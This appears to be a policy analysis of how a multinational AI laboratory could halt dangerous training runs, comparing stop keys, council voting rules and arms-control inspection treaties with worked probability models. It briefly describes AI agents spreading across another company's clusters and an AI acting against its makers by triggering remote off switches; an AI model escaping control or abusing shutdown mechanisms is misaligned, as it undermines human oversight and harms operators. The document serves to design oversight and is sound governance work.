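Without waiting for special chips, a joint laboratory could give each member a physical switch in every data centre, with an officer beside it and a separate way to cut the power if the switch failed. Staff from every member could watch the equipment to make sure nobody bypassed it. This would work as long as the host country allowed the officers to stay. A key inside the chip would matter most if the host expelled them and kept the machines running.

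### Why weaker members would want a key

A smaller state that joined Forethought's project would give up the freedom to do its own large training runs and put money into a project that the United States largely controls. If the project became reckless, or its models began to serve one country, the smaller state could complain or leave. A stop key would let it act before the damage was done, and might give it a reason to join.

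A stop key might also make other members less likely to attack the project. Forethought imagines that if the United States built AGI alone, some countries might threaten cyber attacks, strikes on data centres or even war. The Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany could also refuse to supply chips or the machines that make them. These measures are dangerous or slow, whereas a stop key would be quick and easy to undo. Aarne and Petrie call their mutual veto a less explosive version, "both literally and figuratively", of Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), in which states deter each other from racing for AI dominance by threatening to sabotage each other's projects.

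Their report includes a simple model of when a major power would keep to an AI agreement. Two powers each get a value of 1 from cooperating. Winning an AI race is worth W, while losing the race or suffering a catastrophe is worth nothing. If a race ends in catastrophe with probability d, and otherwise the power that broke the agreement first wins with probability p, then breaking the agreement is worth W × (1 − d) × p. Cooperation is stable as long as this is less than 1.

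With W = 1.5 and d = 10%, cheating is better than cooperating only if p exceeds 1 ÷ (1.5 × 0.9), or about 74%. A stop key could lower p, because the other members could shut down the shared computers as soon as they noticed the cheating. But this threshold depends heavily on W. If winning is worth twice as much as cooperating, the threshold falls to about 56%, and the first to cheat might well have that much of an advantage. Aarne and Petrie chose the numbers as plausible examples rather than measuring them.

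The model also fits a joint laboratory imperfectly. A small founder has almost no chance of winning a race, so the main question is whether the strongest member would cheat. That member could have chips in its companies' data centres, which the laboratory's stop keys would not control. It might also have copied the weights. Stop keys would therefore be a much stronger guarantee under MAGIC's ban on outside runs than in a laboratory whose members' companies keep competing with it.

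### Why stronger members would refuse

The United States would pay for much of Forethought's project and provide much of the talent, so it has little reason to let any one of eight partners shut it down. A president would have to explain to voters why a foreign leader could switch off computers on American soil. Forethought itself doubts that the United States would agree, which may be the strongest practical objection to the kill switches. Its softer variant gains American support by taking most of the power away from the other partners.

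Sastry and colleagues see a broader problem. Sharing control makes it harder for one reckless actor to start a dangerous run, but it also gives enormous power to everyone who can veto one. Well-meant rules that let many parties block a decision have often held up useful projects. A safe run is also more likely to be halted by mistake or for strategic reasons when nine parties can object than when only one can.

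Key holders would have the same problem with secret evidence as the safety board. Sastry and colleagues suggest cryptographic proofs that could confirm a fact about a run without revealing anything else, though they say these need more research. A shared key also creates a security risk. Sastry and colleagues warn that criminals, or an AI system acting against its makers' wishes, might use a remote off switch to disable computers. If any one of nine keys can stop the laboratory, a thief needs to steal only the worst-protected one. If a run needs all nine signatures to start, a thief would need all nine keys to start one, but could still stop the work by keeping any one government from signing.

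### The Baruch Plan and the veto

States argued over a similar question at the start of the nuclear age. On 14 June 1946 Bernard Baruch, the American representative, presented a plan to the United Nations Atomic Energy Commission for an international authority over atomic energy. An earlier American proposal, the Acheson-Lilienthal plan, had left out enforcement to avoid suggesting distrust of the Soviet Union. According to the US government history on OSTI, Baruch's one major change was to add penalties that no state could veto in the Security Council.

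Baruch's objection to the veto was narrow. In his speech, he demanded "immediate, swift, and sure punishment" for anyone who broke the agreement (Atomic Archive, *The Baruch Plan*). The UN Charter allowed penalties only if all five great powers agreed, so a great power that broke the rules could block its own punishment. "There must be no veto to protect those who violate their solemn agreements", he said, in the version Evatt cabled (*Evatt to Chifley and Makin*, Australian diplomatic records). He added that he was concerned with the veto only as it affected atomic energy.

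Some newspapers understood him more broadly. *Control of Atomic Energy*, a dispatch printed in New Zealand (Papers Past), reported that he wanted no veto in the atomic authority itself, which would have meant that one state could not stop the authority's work either. His speech supports only the narrower reading. The commission adopted its report, including the rule against vetoes on punishment, by ten votes to none on 30 December 1946. Kihss (1946) reported from the meeting that the Soviet Union and Poland abstained and that the Soviet representative, Andrei Gromyko, repeated his objection. The plan never took effect.

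Baruch's argument is compatible with letting a single member halt training, because a state that stops the laboratory's work is not shielding itself from punishment. But it counts against letting a member veto new safety rules after breaking the old ones, which flexHEG would allow because it requires every approver's signature. It also counts against requiring every member's consent to stop a run, since the member responsible for a dangerous run could then keep it going.

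The Soviet objection applies equally to a joint laboratory. A state that expects the others to outvote it will want to keep a veto. In Forethought's project, the smaller founders would expect to be outvoted, and a stop key would reassure them. In a council with one vote per state, the United States would fear being outvoted and might demand a right to keep a run going. A provisional halt that any member could order, and that the others had to confirm within a few days, might satisfy both the smaller states and the United States. Each state would have time to make its case without gaining permanent control over the work, provided that the member whose conduct caused the alarm could not block the confirmation alone.

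## A vote of the member states' council

If one member state can order a provisional halt and the others have to confirm it, the council has to vote. The result depends on how many votes each member has (the weights), how many votes a proposal needs to pass (the threshold), and whether work continues or stops if no proposal passes (the default).

### Weights, thresholds and defaults

Suppose nine members have one vote each and a proposal needs five votes to pass. After an alarm, four members vote to stop the run, three vote to continue and two do not answer. Neither side has five votes, so the default applies.

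A high voting threshold makes the default outcome harder to change. On a nine-member council, if stopping a run takes six votes, any four members can keep it going by withholding theirs, and if continuing takes six votes, any four can stop it the same way.

| Rule, with nine equal votes | Members needed to stop the run | Members needed to keep it going |
|---|---|---|
| Run stops if three vote to stop | Three | Seven |
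| Run stops if five vote to stop | Five | Five |
| Run stops if six vote to stop | Six | Four |
| Run continues only if five vote to continue | Five | Five |
| Run continues only if six vote to continue | Four | Six |

Even under a simple majority rule, a member that does not vote affects the result. Its absence helps the run continue if five votes are needed to stop it, and helps stop the run if five votes are needed to continue it.

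The laboratory also has to decide whether the threshold is a share of all members or only of those who vote. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996, which prohibits all nuclear explosions, uses both methods. According to CTBTO, the organisation set up to implement the treaty, matters of substance normally require two thirds of those present and voting in the conference of all member states, but two thirds of all members in the smaller executive council. Counting only those who vote makes it easier to act at night, but if six of nine members attend and one abstains, a simple majority of three votes to two could decide for all nine.

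### Forethought's voting arithmetic

Forethought ties votes to equity, meaning each member's ownership share in the project. The United States would hold 52% and the other eight founders 15% together, while other countries and companies could buy 23% in stages. The remaining 10% would go to all countries in good standing, meaning those that have not trained very large models without permission or attacked a member. Half of that 10% would be divided equally among these countries and half by population, so India, with more than a sixth of the world's people, would get about 0.9%.

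Most decisions need a simple majority of votes. Major decisions, which need two thirds, include choosing the company that builds the AI, deploying a model, releasing its weights and amending the treaty. Halting a run is not on the list, so a simple majority appears to be enough. The United States could therefore order a halt alone, or block one that every other member supported.

The list includes enforcing the project's agreements. The project would follow a scaling policy that members adopt by a two-thirds vote, and a state that wanted the run to continue could argue that halting it for breaching that policy counts as enforcement. If the argument succeeded, the United States could no longer order the halt alone, though it could still block one. Members might also spend the first hours of an emergency arguing about which threshold applied. In such disputes, the test ban treaty applies the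 higher threshold unless enough members to meet that threshold decide otherwise. A laboratory that wanted quick halts would need to apply the lower threshold by default.

The nine founders together hold 67% of the votes, barely more than the 66.7% that a major decision requires. If the eight smaller founders have equal shares, each holds just under 1.9%, so the founders could deploy a model without other countries' votes only if they were unanimous. But the United States wouldn't need the other founders if one rich country bought the whole 23%. Together, the two would have 75% and could deploy a model over the objections of all the others.

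Forethought's summary of the proposal includes a second test that would prevent this. Major decisions would also need the agreement of two thirds of the nine founding members (six), so four small founders with about 7.5% of the votes could block a deployment. The draft treaty attached to the same note omits this test, so negotiators who worked from the draft would remove most of the smaller founders' influence, perhaps without noticing.

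The draft also leaves unclear which equity counts. Companies can own shares but cannot vote, and nobody votes unsold shares. Before the project sells any of the 23%, only 77 points of equity could carry votes, and the United States would hold 52 of them, or 67.5%. If the council counted only those votes, the United States could pass every major decision alone, including treaty amendments, until more than 78 points carried votes. The draft also does not make clear whether the 10% for countries in good standing carries votes, because it lists influence over decisions as a benefit of membership, and many of those countries would not be members.

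Forethought concedes that this distribution underrepresents most of the world's population, but doubts that the United States would accept less influence. The founders could still spread the power to stop a run more widely, without changing anyone's share, by changing what the council votes on. The table applies the draft's thresholds, with the second test, to four possible votes, assuming that all equity carries votes.

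| Question for the council | Votes needed to pass | What the United States can do alone | What the other founders can do without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop the run, as an ordinary decision | Over 50% | Stop it or keep it going | Nothing |
| Stop the run, as a major decision | Two thirds, and six founders | Keep it going | Any four can keep it going |
| Continue the run, as an ordinary decision | Over 50% | Stop it or keep it going | Nothing |
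| Continue the run, as a major decision | Two thirds, and six founders | Stop it | Any four can stop it |

Adding "halting a run" to the list of major decisions would make dangerous runs harder to stop, though it might seem cautious because a halt is important. Adding "continuing a run after an alarm" instead would give smaller founders a real safeguard. It would also be much harder to abuse than a stop key for each state, because four smaller founders would have to agree before they could stop a run.

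### Letting a minority stop the work

A 2026 proposal is based on the idea that stopping should take less agreement than continuing. It would create an international body to gather most of the world's frontier computing power into a few monitored sites, with remote off-switches on the equipment. About 30% of the member states could trigger the switches. That figure is only an example, and the final threshold could be above half, which would prevent a minority from using the switches. A large enough minority could also vote to pause AI progress against the body's wishes, though the proposal gives no threshold for this vote.

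The 30% threshold should be low enough to prevent a group of states from protecting a dangerous project by refusing to act, and high enough that one state, or a handful, cannot abuse the switches. The protection against abuse is weaker in a laboratory with few member states. Among a hundred members, 30% means thirty governments, but among nine it means three, and three close allies could easily agree on a halt that suited them.

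Who can stop a run also depends on whether the 30% refers to states or votes. If each of the nine founders counts equally, any three small ones can stop the run. If the rule uses Forethought's weights, the United States meets the threshold by itself, while the other eight founders together do not. Under the proposal, each member counts equally, which suits states that worry about being outvoted.

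The proposal lets the body impose sanctions, such as restricting a state's access to AI models, and requires more votes for harsher ones. A joint laboratory could apply the same rule to halts. Three of nine members might be able to suspend a run, five to keep it suspended for weeks, and seven or eight to delete the weights. A mistaken vote by three members would then do limited harm.

### The council in the draft superintelligence treaty

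The 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* argues that using current methods to build superintelligence (AI much more capable than people at every mental task) would kill everyone. The book's website has a draft treaty to prevent this. The treaty would create an international agency rather than a laboratory, but the agency's council would have the same difficulty deciding quickly.

Article III of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* gives the council 15 members with one vote each: the five permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten elected states. Ten members make a quorum. If the council does not reach consensus within 24 hours, a majority of the members present and voting decides. No great power would have a veto, and if only ten members voted, six could outvote the rest.

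The 24-hour limit could apply to almost all of the council's decisions or only to changes in technical limits. The clause mentions "matters of substance", which supports the broader reading, but it comes straight after the rules on changing technical limits and directs the council to "accept the changes" if a majority agrees. Other decisions also need a majority, so the readings differ mainly in whether those decisions have a deadline. Neither reading expressly includes an order to halt a run.

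However, the agency's director-general can come close to halting a training run. If waiting would pose a security risk, the director-general can immediately change the limit on how much computing a run may use, and lowering it would presumably outlaw every run above the new limit. The change lapses after 30 days unless the council approves it, so a state that wanted the work to resume would only have to block a majority.

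The test ban treaty's conference also waits 24 hours for consensus, but then requires a two-thirds majority of those voting. The superintelligence treaty would require only a simple majority, which would make the limits easier to tighten in an emergency but equally easy to loosen.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar treaty with very different voting rules. The paper comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the dangers of advanced AI. The treaty's council would begin with only the United States and China and would decide by consensus, with no time limit. A technical body would make quick decisions. It could order a pause in a run, or in a whole class of runs, if monitoring showed worrying abilities or behaviour. The pause would last until that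 body considered the work safe.

The technical body could act faster than the council could vote, but each council member could veto its decisions, apparently including a pause. The state responsible for a dangerous run could then overturn the order to stop it, which is close to what Baruch wanted to avoid. Scher and colleagues are stricter about starting a run. Runs above 10²² operations would need written approval from both American and Chinese inspectors at the site, so either country could prevent a run that it could not reliably stop later.

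### Chemical weapons inspections

Two existing treaties let a state request an urgent inspection of another state it suspects of cheating. If the council responsible does nothing, the inspection goes ahead under one treaty but not under the other.

Under Article IX of the Chemical Weapons Convention, a state can demand a challenge inspection of any site in another member state. It sends the request to the executive council and the director-general at the same time, and preparations begin as soon as the director-general confirms that the request is complete. The inspected state must get at least 12 hours' notice before the inspectors arrive at its border, and the council's debate may not delay the inspectors.

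The council can cancel the inspection only if it considers the request frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the convention's scope. It has 12 hours to do so, and three quarters of all its members, or 31 of 41, must vote against the inspection. Neither the state requesting the inspection nor the state facing it can take part in the decision. If both sit on the council, the inspection goes ahead if at least nine of the other 39 members don't vote against it.

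The same rule would favour the requesting state much more in a nine-member laboratory, where it would come very close to letting a single member halt a run. Three quarters of nine, rounded up, is seven. If the state that called the halt and the state whose conduct caused the alarm could not vote, all seven remaining members would have to vote against the halt to cancel it. One member supporting the halt or failing to vote would keep the run stopped.

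Excluding the interested states would also change Forethought's arithmetic. If an alarm came from a data centre in the United States, the United States could not vote. The other members would hold 48% of the votes, so a majority would need just over 24%. Whoever had bought the 23% would need only one small founder's support to win, while the eight small founders could not win by themselves. The United States would probably refuse to let late buyers, possibly including China, vote on its data centres when it could not. A compromise would let the United States vote but give each member one vote on this question, regardless of shares.

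The convention has been in force since 1997, but no state is known to have requested a challenge inspection, so nobody has tested whether the council could assemble 31 votes in 12 hours. The threat of an inspection may be enough to deter cheating, or governments may find requesting one too hostile.

### Nuclear test inspections

The negotiators of the test ban treaty disagreed for a long time about whether inspections should need the council's approval. According to the Federation of American Scientists' treaty commentary, *Article IV*, some states wanted a "red-light" system, in which inspections would go ahead unless the council voted against them. Others wanted a "green-light" system, in which the council had to vote in favour, and some of them wanted to require a two-thirds majority. The negotiators compromised on a green-light system that requires 30 of the council's 51 votes, which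 is more than a simple majority (26) but less than two thirds (34).

The treaty sets a deadline for each step, according to the Centre for International Law's *1996 Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty* (1996). The director-general passes the request to the accused state within six hours and to all members within 24. The accused state then has 72 hours to explain itself. The council must decide within 96 hours of receiving the request. If it approves, the inspectors must arrive no later than six days after the council received the request.

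Some states had wanted a compulsory round of consultation before the council began its work. The Federation of American Scientists explains that this could have delayed inspectors until short-lived traces of an explosion had disappeared. The negotiators let the consultation and the council's deliberations run in parallel. Because the 72-hour limit falls before the council's deadline, an accused state that stalls risks an inspection that a prompt answer might have prevented. The council's 96 hours start with the original request, even if the requesting state has to correct it. A joint laboratory could copy both features, so that an incomplete form or a slow reply from a contractor would not postpone the vote.

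Once an inspection has begun, it continues by default. The inspectors send a progress report within 25 days of approval, and they carry on unless a majority of all council members votes within 72 hours to stop them. Drilling for radioactive samples needs a new majority vote, as does extending the inspection beyond 60 days. If the inspectors recommend ending the inspection, it ends unless two thirds of the council vote otherwise. The treaty thus requires 30 states to agree to start an inspection and 26 to agree to stop one, and gives the inspectors considerable influence over when it ends.

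A laboratory would probably want a halt to be easy to impose at first, when the members know little and the machines have been idle for only a few hours, and to need more positive votes to continue as evidence accumulates and costs grow.

The test ban treaty is not in force, because all 44 listed states must ratify it first and several have not. Its rules therefore show only what states could agree on after years of negotiation.

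| | Chemical weapons: challenge inspection | Nuclear tests: on-site inspection |
|---|---|---|
| If the council does nothing | Inspection goes ahead | No inspection |
| Votes needed to change that | 31 of 41 against | 30 of 51 in favour |
| Council's deadline | 12 hours | 96 hours |
| Inspectors' arrival | At least 12 hours after notice to the inspected state | Within six days of the request |
| Same threshold with nine members | Seven against | Six in favour |

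Members might demand stronger evidence for a halt than for an inspection, because a halt stops work in which every member has a stake, while inspectors mostly leave the inspected state's work running. But a short halt doesn't send foreign officials into anyone's secret facilities, as an inspection can.

### Penalties for abusive requests

Both treaties prohibit abusive requests and require evidence. Under the test ban treaty, a request must rest on data from the treaty's monitoring stations, technical information that a state has lawfully obtained itself, or both. It must also give the estimated time and place of the suspected explosion. Some negotiators objected to national data because richer states have better satellites and sensors and could use them selectively. A joint laboratory would have a similar problem, since the members with the most AI experts and the best intelligence services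 would find it easiest to justify a halt.

The Chemical Weapons Convention deals with abusive inspection requests mostly after the inspection. Once the inspectors have reported, the council considers whether the requesting state abused its right and, if so, whether it should pay some of the cost.

The test ban treaty's penalties are more specific. If the council rejects a request as frivolous or abusive, or ends an inspection for that reason, it can make the requesting state pay for the preparations, suspend its right to request inspections, and suspend its right to sit on the council. The Federation of American Scientists notes that the council can do this without asking the conference of all members. These penalties do not apply when a request simply falls short of 30 votes, so a state is not punished for raising a concern that too few others shared.

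These penalties would deter some strategic halts in a joint laboratory, but charging a state for the cost of its halt would work badly. In the earlier example of 100,000 accelerators, a day's full halt wastes $4.8 million. A large state trying to slow a rival might pay that, while a small state with a sincere concern might not risk the charge. Suspending the right to call halts would affect rich and poor members more equally. However, it would also prevent a suspended member from calling a halt that might be justified, so the laboratory could let that member call one if another member supported it.

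Under Article X of the superintelligence treaty on the website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, each state faces at most 20 challenge inspections a year, though a majority of the council can change the limit. A majority must also approve each inspection, after which the state has 24 hours to grant access. The limit spares the council from judging anyone's motives. A similar limit on halts would be riskier, because a laboratory with an unusually dangerous model might reach it in a few weeks.

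Formal requests are public, so either state involved can also misuse them for political theatre. Open Nuclear Network (2024) drew on cases under the chemical and biological weapons conventions to argue that it is easier to build confidence behind the scenes than to resolve concerns in public. The laboratory's members could first try to settle an alarm privately, as both inspection treaties encourage, but the run would have to stay suspended while they talked, or the talks would become another way to delay.

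### Which votes could act within hours

All of these councils are too slow to order the first stop. Even the chemical weapons council's 12 hours is about as long as OpenAI's agents needed to spread across Hugging Face's clusters. At best, the member states' council could confirm or lift the director's provisional halt later the same day. Whether it could act that quickly would depend largely on how many governments had to answer.

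Suppose each of nine members has an 80% chance of getting an authorised vote to the council within six hours, independently of the others. The table gives the chance that enough votes arrive in time, both in this case and if each member's chance is 95%.

| Votes needed, of nine | Each answers 80% of the time | Each answers 95% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Three | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |
| Five | 98% | Over 99.9% |
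| Six | 91% | 99.9% |
| Seven | 74% | 99% |
| All nine | 13% | 63% |

These figures are upper limits, because the members who answer may disagree. Members would also tend to be unreachable at the same time, for example over a holiday or when an attack had disrupted communications. The calculation still shows that a simple majority can work within hours if governments prepare for it, while unanimity almost certainly cannot. Members could raise the chance of a timely vote with little effort by appointing deputies in several time zones and authorizing them in advance to vote for a halt without calling their capitals.

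Forethought's voting weights would allow a very fast halt, because only the United States would have to vote for it. If a halt counted as a major decision, it would need two thirds of the vote. The founders could reach that by themselves only if all nine answered and agreed, which would rarely happen within six hours. Otherwise they would have to wait for votes from countries that had bought shares.

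Of these arrangements, only the chemical weapons rule lets a request take effect without votes in its favour. Under this rule, a slow council would prolong false alarms rather than dangerous runs. If lifting a halt took seven votes, members who agreed that the alarm was false would have at most a 74% chance of lifting it within six hours, and less if the interested states could not vote. A lower threshold, such as five, would reduce that problem but also make it easier for members eager for results to override a warning.

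The default matters most when the members need days to decide. In the earlier example, suspending the run for the test ban treaty's full 96 hours leaves machines idle at a cost of about $19 million. If the run continues during that time, a misbehaving model has more than seven times as long as the agents needed at Hugging Face.

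## False alarms, missed dangers and halts used against rivals

The number of votes needed for a halt also affects how often the council stops safe work and how often it lets dangerous work continue. In a simple model of this effect, nine members each judge independently whether a run is dangerous. Each has a 5% chance of wrongly judging a safe run dangerous and a 60% chance of recognizing a dangerous one. Both figures are assumptions, because nobody has measured how well governments judge AI systems.

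### How the threshold changes the mistakes

If each member sees danger with probability p, the chance that exactly j of the nine see it is

C(9, j) × pʲ × (1 − p)⁹⁻ʲ

where C(9, j) is the number of ways to choose j members from nine. Adding up the results for every j from k to nine gives the chance that at least k members vote to halt. For safe runs p is 0.05, and for dangerous ones it is 0.6.

If any one member can halt the run, it continues only when all nine see no danger. For a safe run, the chance of that is 0.95⁹, or 63%, so the council halts 37% of safe runs. For a dangerous run, it is 0.4⁹, or about 0.03%, so the council catches 99.97% of dangerous runs.

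The table also shows what happens if one of the nine members votes dishonestly. In the fourth column, one member always votes to halt, perhaps to slow a rival. In the last column, one member never votes to halt, perhaps because its own staff caused the alarm.

| Votes needed to halt | Safe runs halted | Dangerous runs halted | Safe runs halted if one member always votes to halt | Dangerous runs halted if one member never votes to halt |
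|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 37% | 99.97% | 100% | 99.9% |
| Two | 7% | 99.6% | 34% | 99% |
| Three | 0.8% | 97.5% | 5.7% | 95% |
| Five | 0.003% | 73% | 0.04% | 59% |
| Nine | Almost none | 1% | Almost none | None |

Requiring three votes instead of one cuts false alarms by a factor of more than 40, and the council misses only about one more dangerous run in 40. Requiring five votes gains little, since false alarms are already rare with three, and the council then misses more than a quarter of the dangerous runs.

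Suppose the council reviews a safe run every week for a year. If any one member can halt it, the council will do so about 19 times. If a halt takes three votes, the council will halt it about once in two years, or three times a year if one member always votes to halt. Requiring three votes therefore protects well against one obstructive member but poorly against two, who need only one sincere mistake among the other seven members to halt the run. That happens in 30% of reviews. Three obstructive members can halt any run.

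### Shared evidence and pressure

Like the earlier calculation for staff who can each stop a run, these figures assume independent judgements, but the members would mostly read the same monitoring data. In the extreme case where all nine rely on one report and always agree, every threshold would halt 5% of safe runs and catch 60% of dangerous ones.

In a more realistic, intermediate case, the members all follow the same report half the time and judge separately the other half. A three-vote rule then halts 2.9% of safe runs and catches 79% of dangerous ones, while even a rule that lets any one member halt a run catches only 80%. Separate sources of information would therefore help more than a lower threshold.

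Pressure from a powerful member is different because it pushes all the votes in the same direction. Suppose eight governments depend on the ninth for chips or military protection, and the ninth wants the run to continue. If this halves every member's chance of voting to halt a dangerous run, from 60% to 30%, a three-vote rule catches 54% of dangerous runs and a five-vote rule catches only 10%. A rule that lets any one member halt the run still catches 96%. So a laboratory dominated by one state has more reason to keep the number of votes required low.

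Unanimous votes can be a warning in such a laboratory. According to *When Consensus Acquits*, a paper on collective verdicts, an honest court is hardest to tell from a captured one when all the judges agree. An optimal rule would therefore distrust a unanimous conviction and accept one with a dissenter. The paper's example is the Sanhedrin, the ancient Jewish court, which acquitted a defendant whom every judge had voted to convict. A joint laboratory need not go that far, but it could have members submit sealed first assessments before they know how the others will vote.

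### The unilateralist's curse

If any one of the nine members can halt a run, the most worried member decides, which causes mistakes even when all nine are sincere. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) explain why in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*. They start with cases where any one party can act alone. For example, twenty countries could each cool the planet by releasing sulphate particles into the air. Nineteen decide against it, but one overestimates the benefits and goes ahead. The more countries there are, the more likely it is that at least one will make that mistake. Similarly, the winner of an auction is often the bidder who most overestimated the item's value.

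In their model, each party's estimate of an action's value is the true value plus a random error. If each of N parties has a probability p of mistaking a harmful action for a good one, the chance that somebody takes it is 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ, the same formula as for the single-member halt. If the harm equals one standard deviation of the errors, p is about 16%, and the chance that somebody takes the action is about 50% with four parties and 79% with nine.

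The unilateralist's curse also applies when one party can block something that needs everyone's agreement. Bostrom and colleagues give the examples of vetoes in the UN Security Council and treaties that take effect only once every signatory has ratified them. They describe blocking as formally equivalent to acting alone, with the sign reversed. So if continuing a run were clearly good, by the same one standard deviation, nine sincere members who each held a stop key would still halt it 79% of the time.

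Making halts temporary reduces the unilateralist's curse but does not remove it. The laboratory still loses time restarting the run, and members who disagree may stop and restart it repeatedly.

#### What the other members' silence means

A member can reduce the curse by asking why nobody else has called a halt. Suppose a run has a 10% chance of being dangerous before anyone looks, and members see danger 12 times as often in dangerous runs as in safe ones. A member who sees danger should then raise their estimate to 57%.

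If it then learns that the other eight examined the run and saw nothing, its estimate should fall to about 0.13%. The estimate should be 3.6% if one of the others also saw danger, 52% if two did, and 97% if three did.

In the earlier example of a possible $5 billion accident, a week's halt was worthwhile if the chance of the accident exceeded about 0.7%, or about 7% if lost time made the halt ten times as expensive. If one member out of nine is alarmed, the implied chance of an accident is below both figures. With two alarmed members it exceeds the lower figure, and with three it exceeds both. The best threshold under these assumptions is therefore two or three votes, depending on how much the delay costs.

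The other members' silence is informative only if they have looked at the alert. A duty officer who sees an alert at two in the morning does not know whether the eight other officers have examined it and found nothing or are asleep. The officer should stop the run so the members can compare their assessments while it is suspended.

According to the post *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed*, people who know they may be wrong act cautiously and so largely escape the unilateralist's curse. Bostrom and colleagues agree in principle. In one version of their model, a sole decision-maker should act whenever the estimated value is positive, but each of four decision-makers should act only if the estimate is at least one standard deviation above zero. They doubt that people can do such calculations in practice, so they suggest the simpler rule of accepting a group decision even when you disagree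 with it. In their simulation with five parties, a majority vote did almost as well as knowing the true value.

Even an arbitrary rule, such as letting the tallest person decide, removes the bias. A laboratory could similarly give one member state at a time the power to halt a run. In the nine-member model, this would stop 5% of safe runs and 60% of dangerous ones, but it would ignore the judgment of the other eight members.

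Scientists have occasionally halted work by agreement. In 1974 many American microbiologists stopped research that combined DNA from different organisms until they could discuss its safety. The moratorium held until scientists agreed on guidelines at a conference at Asilomar in February 1975. Such a moratorium may not work between rival governments with large sums at stake.

#### The case for lone objectors

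Bostrom and colleagues concede that lone actors have often done good. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which showed that the US government knew the Vietnam War was going badly, although most people with access to them presumably thought he should not. But Bostrom and colleagues say that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that where other forces already discourage people from acting alone, the unilateralist's curse may bring the number of lone acts closer to the right level. The essay *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* cites their concession as a reason to reject their conclusion.

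This reply probably strengthens the case for a low threshold in a joint laboratory. Staff and governments have money and prestige invested in a run, and the people on call at OpenAI in June chose to let a suspicious test continue. If members tend to wait too long, a rule that makes them stop slightly too easily partly corrects the bias. How much it corrects depends on how reluctant they are to stop, which nobody will know until the laboratory has handled a few alarms.

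### Strategic voting when everyone must agree

In the first table, requiring unanimity for a halt stops almost no safe runs. That result holds only if members vote according to what they see, and the unanimity rule gives them a reason not to.

A member's vote matters only if the other eight all vote to halt, since otherwise the run continues. If those eight are voting honestly, each has seen danger, and a ninth member who saw none should conclude that its own judgement was wrong and vote to halt. But all nine can reason this way, and if they do, a vote to halt no longer shows that a member saw danger.

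Feddersen and Pesendorfer (1998), in *Convicting the Innocent*, analysed the same problem in juries. They showed that when jurors vote strategically, a unanimity rule may lead to a high probability of both convicting the innocent and acquitting the guilty. Most people expect the rule to protect innocent defendants while letting more guilty ones go free.

Their reasoning also applies to the nine-member council. Suppose again that 10% of runs are dangerous, and that every member favors a halt when the chance of danger exceeds 10%. In equilibrium, where no member can do better by changing its own vote, members who see danger always vote to halt, and those who see none still vote to halt about 83% of the time. The council then stops 20% of safe runs and catches only 52% of dangerous ones.

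Under a three-vote rule, members have no reason to misreport what they see. A member's vote matters only if exactly two others have voted to halt. If it has also seen danger, three members have, and the chance that the run is dangerous is 52%, well above 10%. If it has not, only two have, and the chance is 3.6%, well below 10%. The figures in the first table therefore still hold, with 0.8% of safe runs halted and 97.5% of dangerous ones caught. Under these assumptions, a unanimity rule halts more safe runs and catches fewer dangerous ones.

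Real groups follow the theory only partly. *An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules* (2000) reports a laboratory experiment with groups of three or six people. Under unanimity, many voted for the equivalent of conviction even when their own information pointed to innocence, as the theory predicts, but the groups' final decisions matched the theory less well. Coughlan's *In Defense of Unanimous Jury Verdicts* (2000) questions the result for juries that can end in a mistrial or whose members can talk before voting.

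Both conditions would hold in a council, because members could discuss an alarm before voting and could vote again the next day if the vote failed. Discussion should help if all members want the same thing. But a member hiding a danger in its own work could use the discussion to mislead the others, and if halts require a unanimous vote, it could also block one by itself.

### When a strategic halt pays

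So far, apart from the one dishonest member in the table, everyone has wanted the same outcome. Now suppose that a member calls a strategic halt of d days, which gives it an advantage worth g a day because its own companies keep working. The laboratory's work is worth v a day to all members together, and the member's share of that is s, so each day of halt costs it s × v. The other members may also discover the abuse, with probability q, and impose a penalty F. The member gains from the halt if

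d × (g − s × v) > q × F

If the advantage is worth $40 million a day, the laboratory's work is worth $100 million a day and the member's share is 5%, the member gains $40 million and loses $5 million for each day of halt, a net gain of $35 million. Over 14 days, the net gain is $490 million. If the others detect and punish half of all strategic halts, the penalty has to exceed $980 million to deter a 14-day halt. For a three-day halt, the net gain is $105 million and the penalty has to exceed $210 million.

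Under these assumed values, a member with a 52% share, like the United States in Forethought's project, would lose $52 million a day and gain $40 million, so it would not call such a halt even without a penalty. A member with a strong AI industry and a small share in the laboratory would be most tempted to call one. If states could choose their shares freely, a state that planned to obstruct the work would buy as small a share as possible.

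A detection rate of half is probably optimistic, since sincere members also raise false alarms. If the council reviews 40 safe runs a year, a sincere member with a 5% error rate will wrongly see danger twice a year on average, and four or more times in about one year in seven. A state could therefore add a couple of deliberate false alarms a year without standing out. If the others could prove only one strategic halt in ten, the penalty would have to exceed $4.9 billion to deter a 14-day halt.

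A member loses most of the advantage of calling a halt if the halt also binds the members' own programmes. Under such a halt, it gains nothing on its rivals, loses its $5 million a day and has to leave its own machines idle. It would call one only if it believed the danger was real or wanted something other than a lead, such as a concession from the others.

Secret work quickly weakens this protection. With the figures above, a member that secretly kept more than one eighth of its programme running would gain more than the $5 million a day it lost, leaving aside the cost of its idle machines. If it kept half running, its net gain would be $15 million a day. Assuming the others still caught half of such cases, it would take a penalty of more than $420 million to deter a 14-day halt. So a matching halt works only if members can check each other's data centres.

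### A leak that two partners judged differently

The International Space Station, operated mainly by NASA and the Russian space agency Roscosmos, shows how hard it can be to decide whether a partner is too cautious or not cautious enough. Since 2019, air has leaked through cracks in PrK, a tunnel that connects the Russian module Zvezda to a docking port. Roscosmos is responsible for repairing the tunnel.

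NASA and Roscosmos could both measure the leak on the International Space Station, but they had not agreed on the rate at which it would become untenable. *NASA's Management of Risks to Sustaining ISS Operations through 2030* (2024), by NASA's Office of Inspector General, reports that the leak rate rose to its highest level so far in April 2024, and that NASA then gave the leak the highest rating in its risk system. Roscosmos was confident that it could monitor the leak and close a hatch before the rate became untenable. According to SpaceNews, closing the hatch permanently would leave the station without a port that Russian cargo and crew ships use.

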